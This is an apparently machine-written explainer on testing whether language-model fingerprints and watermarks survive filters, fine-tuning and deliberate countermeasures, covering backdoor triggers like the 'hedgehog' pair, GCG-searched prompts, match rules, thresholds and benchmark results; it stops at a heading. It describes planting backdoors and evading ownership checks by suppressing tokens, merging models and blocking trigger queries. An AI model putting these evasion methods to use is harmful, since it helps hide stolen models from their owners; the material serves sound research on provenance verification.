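# Testing whether language-model fingerprints and watermarks survive detectors and safety fine-tuning

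## What a model fingerprint is and what it has to withstand

A model fingerprint is a signal that lets the developer of a large language model recognise that model, or another model built from it, after others have obtained the weights. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and they cost a great deal to make but almost nothing to copy. Anyone who has the file can run the model, train it further and sell access to it under a new name. The owner is whoever holds the fingerprint and wants to check it, and the host is whoever runs the suspect model. A host that sells access usually does so through an API, an interface that takes in and returns text. The owner then sees only the answers, while the host controls the weights and every prompt and answer.

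### Copied models

At the end of May 2024, two Stanford students and a third developer released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. Within days, a user of Hugging Face, the site where most developers of open models publish them, accused the group of copying. In *llama3-V project is stealing a lot of academic work*, the user, pzc163, pointed out that Llama3-V had the same structure and configuration file as an open model from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest, with the variables renamed.

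The MiniCPM team then tested both models on an unplanned fingerprint, the ability to read ancient Chinese characters on bamboo strips. The team had trained MiniCPM to do this using scans it had not yet published. The two models gave identical readings for 87% of 1,000 such images, while the other pairs of models in the comparison agreed on none. Llama3-V made 236 mistakes and MiniCPM made 194, and 182 of these were the same in both. Shared mistakes are the stronger evidence, because two independent models that could both read the script would agree on the right answers anyway. Peng reported in *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project* that the students apologised and said they had taken their model down.

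That case was easy because the weights were public and MiniCPM's own code ran them once the team had changed the parameter names. Someone serving the model through an API could have kept the weights private and rejected images of bamboo strips.

Weights also leak. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old Mistral model, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. (Quantising a model means storing its weights at lower precision, which makes it smaller.) An owner who shares a model with several customers can put a different mark in each copy to tell them apart.

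### From one query to a verdict

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) gives a simple example of a planted fingerprint. The owner takes a meaningless string of Chinese characters, Japanese syllables and fragments from the model's vocabulary, adds the word "FINGERPRINT", and trains the model to reply ハリネズミ (Japanese for "hedgehog"). For models behind an API, the paper recommends a longer version that asks the model to decrypt the string and expects a reply beginning "Based on my fingerprint, the message is". Ordinary users will not type the string by accident, and an unrelated model is very unlikely to give the expected reply. The experiments used ten such queries with one shared answer, plus five ordinary training examples for each query to keep the model from producing nonsense. Planting all ten in a model with 13 billion weights took less than a minute on one graphics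 processor.

Suppose a host downloads the marked model, trains it on its own data and opens a paid chatbot. The owner buys an account and sends the ten queries. The host's software may add instructions before each query (a system prompt), or refuse the query. It may also pick each word of the reply at random from the model's probabilities, although the owner would prefer that it always pick the most likely word. The owner compares each reply with the expected one under a matching rule chosen beforehand, and the share that match is the fingerprint success rate. The owner also sends the same queries to unrelated models, because a match is evidence only if those models fail to produce it. If the rate is above the agreed threshold for the suspect model and near zero for the unrelated ones, the result supports the claim that the suspect derives from the marked model.

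Once an owner reveals a secret query to prove a claim, every other host can block it. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) therefore assume that in the worst case a fingerprint is useless after one test. They designed a scheme that fits 24,576 fingerprints into Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights.

### Kinds of fingerprint

The hedgehog pair is a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model give a chosen output when a secret trigger appears in the input and leaves its other behaviour mostly unchanged. Attackers plant backdoors to sabotage models, and owners borrowed the technique. The usual method is supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example prompts and desired answers to make those answers more probable. Some schemes edit selected weights directly instead. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues give examples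 of three designs, which differ in how odd the pair looks. The first pairs one string of random words with another. The second starts from a natural sentence about proteins as "the building blocks of life" and answers with a remark on the architect Le Corbusier. Their own design, Perinucleus sampling, answers the protein sentence with "as enzymes in the body", which is sensible but not the most likely continuation. To find such an answer, the owner ranks the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) by probability, skips the top ones that together make up 80%, and picks at random among the next three. Some embedded fingerprints don't use fixed pairs. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to organise its conclusions by private templates whenever a question falls in one subject area. The owner then asks new, natural questions in that area and tests statistically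 for the templates.

Natural fingerprints require no change to the model. One way to find them is to search for a prompt that draws an unusual answer only from the owner's model and its descendants. The search usually relies on greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method that researchers first used to attack chatbots. GCG starts with a filler string and a target answer. It uses the gradient, the quantity that ordinary training uses to adjust weights, to estimate which replacement tokens in the string would make the target more probable. It then tries a batch of replacements, keeps the best and repeats. The survey *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes several variants. TRAP targets a secret number, and ProFLingo targets a factually wrong answer. RoFL starts without a target. It feeds the model an improbable string, records the output, and then optimises the prompt until variants of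 the model give that same answer. Prompts made this way tend to look like gibberish. For example, a RoFL query reproduced in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) mixes scraps of Russian, Chinese, French and English.

Perplexity puts a number on that strangeness. A language model, often a small one, reads the prompt and assigns a probability p to each token given the tokens before it. For a prompt of n tokens,

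log-perplexity = −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)]

and perplexity is e raised to that number. Take "The cat sat down" as four tokens, with invented probabilities of 1/8, 1/32, 1/4 and 1/4. The natural logarithms add up to −8.32, so the log-perplexity is 2.08 and the perplexity is 8, the same as if the model had faced eight equally likely tokens at every step. Swap "down" for a token with a probability of one in a million and the perplexity climbs to about 179. A host can refuse every prompt above some threshold, which is bad news for RoFL queries and for the hedgehog string.

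Other natural fingerprints rely on how a model habitually answers. The owner sends the same questions to both models, extracts features such as word habits or patterns of reasoning from the answers, and measures how similar the features are. The bamboo test was an informal version of this. The questions can be ordinary, so a filter has little to catch. But random sampling changes the wording from one answer to the next, and *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (2026) reports that text signals become unreliable as the host raises the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. To address this, it tests whether the suspect is closer to the owner's model than to a set of public reference models. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) instead restricts the suspect's answers to a limited set and looks for questions that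 separate the owner's model from others, since unrelated models share a lot of public knowledge.

A statistical watermark spreads its signal over a whole answer. In the best-known scheme, a secret key assigns a random "green" part of the vocabulary to each token, and the software that generates text slightly raises the scores of the green tokens when it picks the next one. No single sentence reveals the bias, but it can be detected by counting green tokens over a longer text. If half the vocabulary is green, 200 tokens of unmarked text should contain about 100 green ones, give or take seven, so a count of 130 would be more than four standard deviations above chance. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) notes that a host who takes only the weights does not get this software, so the watermark is lost. To use the watermark as a fingerprint, the owner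 has to train the model to imitate the biased output, so that the weights themselves produce the bias. One scheme limits the bias to a single subject, such as medicine, to preserve quality on other subjects.

An owner who can obtain the suspect's weights can compare the models directly, but plain distance between weights is a poor guide. *Instructional Fingerprinting* measured the distance from LLaMA2 7B and found three unrelated models between 115 and 145 units away, while true derivatives ranged from 0.7 to 189. More careful methods use quantities that change little when someone tries to disguise a model. HuRef combines weight matrices so that reordering them leaves the result unchanged. REEF compares activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it processes text, and TensorGuard compares gradients. The results of such comparisons can still be disputed. In July 2025 an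 entity calling itself HonestAGI published an analysis that found strong similarities between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B, especially, as The Decoder reported, in the distribution of the parameters for attention (the part of the network that relates tokens to one another). Huawei's laboratory replied that it had developed the model independently, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025).

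### Fingerprint or watermark

Researchers disagree on what to call a mark embedded in a model. Shao and colleagues call it "watermarking" and keep "fingerprinting" for methods that leave the model unchanged. Xu and colleagues call both kinds of method fingerprinting. *Instructional Fingerprinting* plants a backdoor but rejects the word "watermark", on the grounds that watermarking research is mostly about text, and *The Shape of Ownership* uses both words for its own method. In *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same trigger-and-response mechanism called "instructional fingerprinting" in one paper and "backdoor watermarking" in another.

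"Fingerprinting does not harm the model" is true by definition as Shao and colleagues use the word "fingerprinting", but as Xu and colleagues use it, the claim is empirical and needs a benchmark. The broader sense of the word includes both embedded fingerprints, which the owner put into the weights, and natural fingerprints, which the owner found there. This sense is more useful for robustness tests because a host's filter or retraining can affect either kind.

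"Watermarking" can also mean marking generated text to show that an AI wrote it, which can be checked from the text alone. Model fingerprinting is a different task because it is used to identify where a model came from, and an owner with only API access has to query the model to find out.

### What a fingerprint has to satisfy

Nasery, Contente and colleagues list five standard criteria:

- Effectiveness: the fingerprint verifies on the model that carries it.
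- Harmlessness: the model does its ordinary work as well as before.
- Reliability: models of other origin do not produce the expected response.
- Robustness: the fingerprint still verifies after changes to the weights, to the way the query reaches the model, or to the way the host samples the answer.
- Stealth: the host cannot easily pick out the fingerprint queries.

Papers label these criteria inconsistently. Some use "uniqueness" for reliability and "persistence" for robustness, and a few use "reliability" for what others call effectiveness. In *Instructional Fingerprinting*, reliability concerns the risk that a publisher falsely claims someone else's model. The criteria also conflict with each other. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues found that queries made of random words lowered the model's benchmark scores the least, presumably because they are so unlike normal use, but these queries are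 also the easiest for a host to filter.

Further training is one of the main threats to a fingerprint, and hosts do it for honest as well as dishonest reasons. Supervised fine-tuning, which is used to plant many fingerprints, can also overwrite them when the host trains the model on other data. Many hosts use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which has about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA might train two thin matrices, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, and add their product to the original. The two thin matrices have about 65,000 numbers in total, or 0.4% as many as the original.

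Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on prompts that each come with a preferred answer and a rejected one. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and measures both probabilities against a frozen copy of the starting model to discourage the new model from drifting too far. In safety fine-tuning, the preferred answer to a harmful request is a refusal. Even if none of the training data relates to the fingerprint, training changes weights on which the fingerprint may depend, and it could also teach the model to decline strange requests in general.

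### Whose defence

"Defence" has conflicting meanings in this field. In research on chatbot security, a perplexity filter is a defence because it stops jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its rules and are often produced with GCG. To an owner whose fingerprint queries were also made with GCG, the same filter is an attack. Nasery, Contente and colleagues say that filters against jailbreaks inspired theirs. A host that has never heard of fingerprints can therefore install such a filter to stop jailbreaks and also defeat the owner's test. Researchers who design fingerprints use "defence" to mean protecting the mark against the host.

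Secrecy about the underlying model does not prove theft. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the coding company Cursor confirmed that its new model, Composer 2, was built on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, after users spotted references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation. A service may not want competitors to know what it runs on, and it also has a security reason for secrecy, since an attacker who knows the base model can rehearse attacks on a downloaded copy. An owner whose query is blocked therefore knows that verification failed but can't infer the host's motive from the block alone.

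## Deciding what counts as a bypass

Researchers count other outcomes besides a blocked query as successful attacks on a fingerprint. A figure such as "90% evasion" is meaningful only once the tester has decided what the host can do, which replies count as matches, how many matches justify an accusation, and how much damage to the model the host would accept. Published tests differ on these points, so nearly the same replies can count as a successful attack in one test and a failed attack in another.

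### The adversary

A threat model sets out what an adversary knows, what it has and what it must preserve. In the threat model of Nasery, Contente and colleagues, the adversary is the host, which has the marked model's weights and can run or change them offline without limit. It knows the algorithm that generated the fingerprints, so it can plant some of its own and practise on them. It doesn't know the owner's random choices, so it doesn't know the actual fingerprint queries and answers. It must keep giving its customers useful replies, and it cannot run a different model of the same quality.

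That last assumption rules out the simple countermeasure of having another strong model rewrite every reply. The justification is that a host with such a model would have no reason to steal one. This is convincing for a leaked frontier model, but less so for the models in the experiments, which have roughly one to eight billion weights, because anyone can download several others of that size.

*Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) assumes nearly the reverse. Its host runs several models, each with a different owner's fingerprint, as an ensemble that combines their outputs into one reply. The host knows nothing about how the owners made their triggers. It wants every fingerprint to fail while the ensemble performs at least as well as its best member. A scheme could withstand this host but fail against one that has read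 the paper describing the scheme, or vice versa. The result also depends on whose fingerprint the tester checks. In one ensemble of three models, five of one owner's ten queries still produced the expected answer, while all the other two owners' queries failed.

Most hosts add a system prompt, quantise the weights, fine-tune on their own data or raise the temperature without thinking about fingerprints, so they aren't adversaries in either sense. Shao and colleagues' benchmark consists mainly of these ordinary changes. Its only two deliberate manipulations are rewriting the query with a smaller model and adding random noise to the model's token scores. This kind of test estimates how often an owner would recognise the derivatives people actually make, but it gives little idea of what happens when a host studies the scheme and designs a countermeasure. An adaptive test examines that case.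 Nasery, Contente and colleagues argue that most earlier claims of robustness rest on ordinary changes alone.

A paper's threat model can also allow a stronger adversary than its experiments test. *The Shape of Ownership* allows the adversary to know the general design of its method, but not the private templates, the queries or the detector's settings. The experiments use generic changes that don't exploit the design, such as translating replies into French and back, pruning (removing weights that matter little) and fine-tuning on public datasets. The detector examines only the last sentence of each reply, so an obvious adaptive test would rewrite just that sentence. The paper describes resistance to adaptive removal as an open problem.

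### Matching a reply

Suppose the owner expects the reply "Based on my fingerprint, the message is ハリネズミ". Nasery, Contente and colleagues compare several rules for deciding whether a suspect's reply is close enough:

- Prefix: the reply must begin with the expected text. If the host's model adds "Sure!" at the front, the match fails.
- Substring: the expected text may appear anywhere, so "Sure!" does no harm, but a change of wording inside the sentence does.
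- Keyword: only the distinctive part has to appear. "The decrypted text reads ハリネズミ" would pass.
- Any of several paraphrases: the owner asks the same question in different words and accepts the fingerprint if at least one reply contains the keyword.

For long expected replies, they also use ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. They set the cut-off at 0.9 so that replies from unmarked models don't pass.

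Depending on which of these rules is used, the same attack can truthfully be reported as evading 38% or 100% of fingerprint queries. The same researchers tested a simple countermeasure on Instructional Fingerprinting, the scheme with the hedgehog reply, by barring the model from using its most probable tokens at the start of each answer. Under a prefix rule that compares tokens, the countermeasure evaded 100% of the queries. Under a prefix rule that compares text, it evaded 80%, because the model's next choices included variants of the expected word, such as the same word split into different tokens. Under the keyword rule, it evaded only 38%, because the model often gave the fingerprint answer later in the reply.

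Their case study, with 16 fingerprints per model, shows a similar gap. Changing only the first token of the reply achieved 100% evasion under the prefix rule, but under the keyword rule it achieved about 50% on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and almost 70% on Qwen-2.5-7B. Stronger suppression reached 100% under the keyword rule too, so lenient matching made evasion harder but didn't prevent it.

Lenient matching can also hurt the owner, since it makes accidental matches more likely. One of the fingerprints in the study has the expected answer "Pl", a single token that the marked model completes as "Plum blossoms". After suppression, the model answered with a sentence containing "Plunge", which the substring rule counts as a match. An unrelated model that began its answer with "Plants" or "Please" would match as well. The tester therefore has to measure the false match rate by sending the queries to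 unrelated models and applying the same rule, rather than reuse a rate measured under a stricter one.

Paraphrases have a similar effect. Suppose the owner tries four wordings of each fingerprint query, and a countermeasure defeats each wording independently with probability 0.9. It then defeats all four with probability 0.9⁴, or 66%. But an unrelated model that matches one wording in a thousand would match about four fingerprints in a thousand, and the owner gives the host four times as many queries to notice.

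Two smaller settings also belong in the matching rule: how much of the reply the owner reads and how many replies the owner collects per query. Nasery, Contente and colleagues let the model generate up to 24 tokens and limited suppression to fewer than the first 16, so an owner who read further might find answers that their test missed. Unless a scheme called for something else, they collected one reply per query and had the model always choose its most probable token, a setting that a commercial host may not offer.

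### From matches to a verdict

If m of n fingerprint queries match, the fingerprint success rate (FSR) is m / n, and

evasion rate = 1 − m / n

Many papers call the evasion rate the "attack success rate". It counts every failed match as a success for the countermeasure, including those that would have failed anyway. In *The Shape of Ownership*, the Chain & Hash scheme matched only 7 of its 10 queries on a marked Qwen2.5-3B model before anyone tampered with it, so the evasion rate was already 30%. When the testers raised the temperature to 1.0, the model matched 3 of 10. The evasion rate was then 70%, but the number of matches had fallen by only 57%. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which studies watermarks in generated text, avoids this problem by calculating its raw success rate only over texts that the detector recognised before the attack. A fingerprint test can do the same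 by recording each query's result before and after the countermeasure.

A refusal defeats the query, so it belongs in the evasion rate, but it isn't evidence that the suspect is a different model. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026), a paper on identifying models from the number of tokens a provider reports for a given text, therefore sorts evidence into informative, uninformative and error. Rate limits, data policies and missing usage figures removed half of its held-out model pairs from the strict evaluation.

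The online guide *Evaluation for LLM Fingerprinting* defines FSR in three ways, depending on the type of fingerprint. For backdoors and optimised prompts, it is the share of prompt-reply pairs that match. For fingerprints based on weights, it is the cosine similarity of two vectors, and for a binary message hidden in the weights, it is the share of bits recovered correctly. An FSR of 50% would be overwhelming evidence if it measured how often a backdoor produced the reply "hedgehog", but guessing would recover about 50% of the bits in a binary message.

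#### Where to put the threshold

A decision threshold sets how many matches count as detection. *The Shape of Ownership* applies a different threshold to each scheme it compares. Instructional Fingerprinting needs one match in eight queries, and Chain & Hash needs two in ten. After the testers fine-tuned marked models on Dolly, a public set of instructions and answers, each scheme had one match left. The paper therefore records Instructional Fingerprinting as detected and Chain & Hash as not detected.

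The rule for the scheme with 1,024 Perinucleus fingerprints is much stricter. The owner needs at least

√(−(1,024 / 2) × ln α) + 1,024 / 3

matches, where α is the acceptable risk of accusing an unrelated model. With α at one in a thousand, this comes to 401 matches, or 39%. The term 1,024 / 3 presumably reflects the design, in which the owner picks each answer at random from three candidates. In one test a marked Llama model still gave 362 of the expected answers, and the verdict was "not detected", although the unmarked models had given none. Someone who saw only the verdict would think that the fingerprint had vanished.

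For its own method, *The Shape of Ownership* derives the threshold from unmarked models. The detector found no false matches in 100 maths answers from each of three such models. Zero in 100 doesn't prove that the rate is zero, so the paper looks for the highest rate p that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no matches:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 2.95%

At that rate, an unrelated model would produce 2.95 matches in 100 queries on average. The paper applies Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent yes-or-no outcomes is likely to exceed its average. For a risk of one in a thousand, the margin is √((100 / 2) × ln 1,000), or 18.6. Adding this to the average and rounding up gives a threshold of 22 matches in 100.

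This threshold is cautious, since an exact binomial calculation with the same inputs gives 10. However, it depends on the 2.95% figure, which the paper calibrated on maths questions. On medical questions, the unmarked models matched 6 to 10 times in 100, and using 10 in 100 in the same procedure would raise the threshold to about 35. The marked models scored far above both thresholds on unaltered medical replies, so those verdicts hold, but the one-in-a-thousand guarantee doesn't carry over from one subject to another.

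Other methods need a different baseline. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) records which of two words a model prefers in reply to each prompt. Unrelated models can agree on many of these choices because they share training data or have similar architectures, so the method sets its threshold from the agreement expected of unrelated models. *AdaptPrint* (2026) compares a service with a pool of candidate models and uses the gap between the two best scores, so it can conclude that the service runs none of them.

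Whatever rule the owner uses, they have to set it before testing the suspect model. Even a threshold set in advance may not work on new models. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* froze a threshold that had separated related from unrelated models perfectly during development. On a held-out set, that threshold identified only half of the related pairs that were eligible for testing.

#### Error rates

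The false positive rate is the share of unrelated models that the test wrongly identifies as derivatives, and the true positive rate is the share of real derivatives that it finds. Lowering the threshold raises both. Plotting one against the other for every threshold gives a curve. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen derivative scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated model. A perfect test has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

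AUC gives weight to thresholds that no owner could use, such as one that flags 40% of innocent hosts. Partial AUC covers only the part of the curve with few false positives. Shao and colleagues compute it up to a 5% false positive rate and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. They also report the true positive rate at 1% false positives, which is easier to interpret. The choice of metric affects the ranking. TRAP has a higher AUC than Model Equality Testing, which compares the distributions of two models' answers, but at 1% false positives TRAP finds 23% of derivatives and Model Equality Testing finds 36%.

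Even a 1% false positive rate can be too high. Suppose an owner screens 1,000 services, of which 20 run copies of its model. A test that detects 36% of copies at that false positive rate would flag about seven copies and ten services that don't run the model.

Plain accuracy is the least informative of these measures. A simple baseline by Shao and colleagues classified 88% of pairs correctly but had an AUC of only 0.58. The benchmark covers seven foundation models, so roughly six in seven pairs are unrelated, and a program that always answered "unrelated" would be about as accurate.

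Small control groups limit the precision of all these numbers. *The Shape of Ownership* reports no false accusations among three unmarked models. By the same reasoning that gave 2.95% above, zero in three rules out only false positive rates above 63%. The claimed rate of one in a thousand therefore depends on the statistical derivation and its assumption that queries are independent.

#### A worked example

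Suppose a countermeasure defeats each fingerprint query with probability 0.9, and an unrelated model matches each query by accident with probability 0.001. Suppose also that the queries succeed or fail independently. With 16 fingerprints, the chance that a real copy gives at least one match is

1 − 0.9¹⁶ = 81%

Requiring two matches rules out the cases with exactly one, which have a probability of 16 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁵, or 33%. That leaves 49%. For the unrelated model, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or 1.6%, and the chance of at least two is about 0.012%. The table extends the calculation to 128 fingerprints.

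| Matches required | Copy verifies, 16 queries | Unrelated model verifies, 16 queries | Copy verifies, 128 queries | Unrelated model verifies, 128 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 1.6% | over 99.99% | 12% |
| 2 | 49% | 0.012% | over 99.99% | 0.75% |
| 4 | 7% | under 0.0001% | 99.9% | 0.001% |

An owner can therefore detect a copy almost every time even when the evasion rate is 90%. With 128 fingerprints and a threshold of four matches, the owner catches the copy 99.9% of the time and accuses an unrelated model about once in 100,000 tests. The larger set requires a higher threshold because, under the one-match rule, the owner would wrongly accuse one unrelated model in eight.

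Fu and colleagues treat 90% to 100% evasion as effective. With ten fingerprints per model, 90% evasion means that one query still matched, which is enough to detect the host under the one-match rule for Instructional Fingerprinting.

Everything in the table assumes that fingerprints fail independently, but fingerprints from one scheme tend to fail together. Fu and colleagues report 36 results for countermeasures that don't use an ensemble, and in 34 of them either all ten fingerprints failed or all ten survived. A prompt-based countermeasure that reacts to words like "FINGERPRINT" in the query defeated every Instructional Fingerprinting query and none from the other two schemes. Merging a marked Qwen model with a clean one defeated all ten of its fingerprints at a 5:5 ratio but none at 4:6. An owner doesn't know which countermeasure the host runs, so from the owner's side the failures are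 correlated.

Suppose the 16 fingerprints come from four templates, and the countermeasure either recognises a template and defeats all four of its queries, or misses it and defeats none. If it recognises each template with probability 0.9, the average evasion rate is still 90%. But the chance of at least one match falls from 81%, the figure when each query is defeated independently, to 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. If all the fingerprints share one template, the chance is 10%, however many fingerprints there are.

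Accidental matches can be correlated too. If one unrelated model in a thousand gives the shared answer to every query, requiring two matches leaves the false positive rate at 0.1%, about eight times the figure in the table. Nasery, Contente and colleagues recommend that owners make fingerprints independent. A tester can let readers check for dependence by publishing the result of each query, grouped by template, as well as the average.

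Sample size matters even when the queries are independent. If all 16 fingerprints fail, the measured evasion rate is 100%, but the true chance of a match could still be as high as 17% by the same 5% criterion. If 128 out of 128 fail, that upper limit drops to 2.3%. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* uses 20 fingerprints per protected model and notes that using more would reduce the variance but require more queries.

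### What the host gives up

A host can evade any fingerprint by replying with random words. An evasion rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports how much less useful the host's replies became at the same settings.

Li and colleagues measured how much requiring acceptable text quality can change the ranking of removal methods. They tested ways of removing the green-token watermark from text generated by a Llama model. SIRA, which rewrites only the suspicious passages, removed the watermark from 82% of the texts that the detector had recognised. DIPPER, which paraphrases the whole text, removed it from 78%. The researchers then counted a removal only if an automatic judge also rated the new text's quality acceptable. SIRA's rate fell to 42% and DIPPER's to 63%, which put DIPPER ahead. Part of each drop comes from a change of denominator, because the stricter measure divides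 by all the texts, including the 7% that the detector had missed at the start. That change alone would lower SIRA's rate only to about 76%, so poor quality probably explains most of the rest.

This test needs to be slightly different for model fingerprints because customers don't send fingerprint queries, so the quality of the replies to them matters little to the host. The tester should measure evasion on the secret queries and utility on ordinary prompts, using the same countermeasure settings for both. If a paper takes its evasion rate from an aggressive setting and its utility from a mild one, it hasn't shown that a host can achieve both at once.

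Researchers also disagree about which model to use as the baseline for utility. Nasery, Contente and colleagues apply each countermeasure to the unmarked base model and divide the resulting average accuracy on four benchmarks by the same model's accuracy without the countermeasure. They use the unmarked model so that the ratio excludes any damage done by the fingerprint. Fu and colleagues instead compare the ensemble with the fingerprinted model.

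In an invented example, the unmarked model scores 60, planting the fingerprint lowers this to 54, and a countermeasure reduces any starting score by 5%.

- Countermeasure on the unmarked model: 57 out of 60, or 95%.
- Countermeasure on the marked model, relative to the marked model: 51.3 out of 54, also 95%.
- Countermeasure on the marked model, relative to the unmarked model: 51.3 out of 60, or 85.5%.

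A host that only ever had the marked weights loses 5% of its model's performance by evading the test. Its customers receive a model 14.5% worse than the original, mostly because of the owner's fingerprint. The example assumes that the countermeasure reduces the performance of the base and marked models by the same proportion, but in practice it might not. Some countermeasures act when the model is unusually confident about a token. If planting the fingerprint also made the model overconfident on ordinary questions, such a countermeasure would interfere more often with the marked model than with the base model. Reporting both models' scores with and without the countermeasure would show whether the losses differ.

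The choice of baseline makes a large difference in Fu and colleagues' data. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 58% on their tasks with either of two fingerprints, but only 25% with the third, Implicit Fingerprint. An ensemble that scored 50% would be twice as accurate as the model with Implicit Fingerprint, but still less accurate than the same Llama with either of the other two. So "no loss of utility" relative to a fingerprinted model may only mean that the fingerprint had already damaged the model.

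Average accuracy also leaves out some drawbacks of a bypass. Nasery, Contente and colleagues found that suppression hurt TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, more than their other benchmarks, so a host whose customers mostly ask such questions would lose more accuracy than the average suggests. The ensembles in Fu and colleagues' main tests run three models for every reply, which takes more computation even when accuracy improves. The main drawback of a filter on incoming prompts may be the number of ordinary customers it turns away.

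There is no agreed limit on acceptable loss of model quality. A sensible limit would depend on the host's alternatives, because the host gains nothing by stealing a model if evasion makes it worse than one they could use legally for the same price. The tester should choose the limit before running the test and report the highest evasion rate that stays within it.

### Three meanings of "bypass"

In *AdaptPrint*, the auditor is the one trying to get past the safeguards. The service checks whether incoming questions are safe and on topic, and whether outgoing replies comply with its policies. An auditor's query counts as a bypass if the service answers it normally. A high bypass rate helps the owner, but it only means that the owner received replies to examine.

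A fingerprint can also be said to bypass retraining if the model still gives the expected answers after the host has trained it further. This too favours the owner. But when Nasery, Contente and colleagues write that an attack bypasses authentication, they mean that the host escapes verification, so a high rate favours the host. "Attack success rate" is also ambiguous. Nasery, Contente and colleagues count an attack as successful when it prevents a true match. In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026), the rate measures how well a weak model passes for a stronger one in a fingerprint test, so a successful attack produces a false match.

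These outcomes can occur in almost any combination. A query may pass every filter but reach a model that has lost the answer through retraining. The host can also avoid identification while the fingerprint remains intact in the weights, if the host's software suppresses the reply.

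## Choosing the models, access and deployment settings

A fingerprint that can be verified when a model runs without a system prompt can fail when one is added, and a fingerprint that works on a chat model can fail on its base model. A robustness claim therefore holds only for settings like those tested. Most published tests use open models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters, presumably because testers need access to the weights to build derivatives and can run these models on one or two GPUs.

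### What the owner can observe

A model's owner may have access to the suspect model's weights, its next-token probabilities, or only its text. The widest comparison between weight access and text access is LeaFBench, Shao and colleagues' benchmark. It starts from seven foundation models: Qwen2.5 in two sizes (7 and 14 billion weights), Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 2B and TinyLlama 1.1B. These models and their derivatives make up 149 instances.

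Sixty-five of the 149 instances are separate sets of weights from Hugging Face. They cover six kinds of change: instruction tuning, general fine-tuning, parameter-efficient fine-tuning such as LoRA, quantisation, merging with another model, and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). The other 84 are the seven instruction-tuned models, each run under 12 settings: six system prompts of three kinds, three sampling settings, one retrieval set-up, one query rewriter and one source of random noise. Counting each kind of prompt separately gives seven kinds of runtime change, and 13 kinds of change in all. Pairing 13 source models (seven instruction-tuned and six base) with all 149 instances gives 1,937 pairs. The task is to determine, for each pair, whether the second model derives from the first.

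Shao and colleagues ran eight methods on these pairs. The last column gives the share of derivatives each method found at a 1% false positive rate.

| Method | What it reads | AUC | Derivatives found |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | Weights | 0.995 | 99% |
| HuRef | Weights | 0.994 | 94% |
| REEF | Activations | 0.896 | 63% |
| Gradient | Gradients | 0.798 | 37% |
| TRAP | Text | 0.712 | 23% |
| Model Equality Testing | Text | 0.654 | 36% |
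| LLMmap | Text | 0.632 | 25% |
| SEF | Text | 0.581 | 28% |

PDF compares how widely the attention weights vary from layer to layer. LLMmap asks a few handwritten questions and uses a trained network to turn the answers into a vector. SEF, a simple baseline, averages vectors that represent the meaning of the answers. Access to the weights helps a lot, but the results also depend on what the owner computes from them. Even with the weights, the gradient method found barely more derivatives than the best text-only method.

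All eight are natural fingerprints, so LeaFBench provides no evidence about hedgehog-style backdoors or any other embedded scheme. The text-only scores also depend on how much effort the testers spent on each method. Shao and colleagues limited TRAP's prompt search to 100 rounds, which they considered sufficient. TRAP still took nearly 11,000 seconds on four Qwen models, while PDF and REEF took under 50 seconds.

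ZeroPrint, a later method described in *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), narrowed the gap only slightly. It asks the suspect model to complete pieces of code, swaps some words for near-synonyms, and estimates how much the answers change. Using text alone, it reached an AUC of 0.720 on LeaFBench and detected 37% of derivative models at a 1% false-positive rate.

Access to token probabilities falls between access to weights and access to text alone. Some APIs return probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, but LeaFBench includes no method that reads them from the suspect model. An owner can also compute probabilities without the host's help. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* describes a method called TOPF, which feeds the suspect's answers to the owner's model and to public reference models, and records the probability each model assigns to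 every token. The suspect has to return only text, but the owner needs the weights of all the other models.

### Base and instruction-tuned sources

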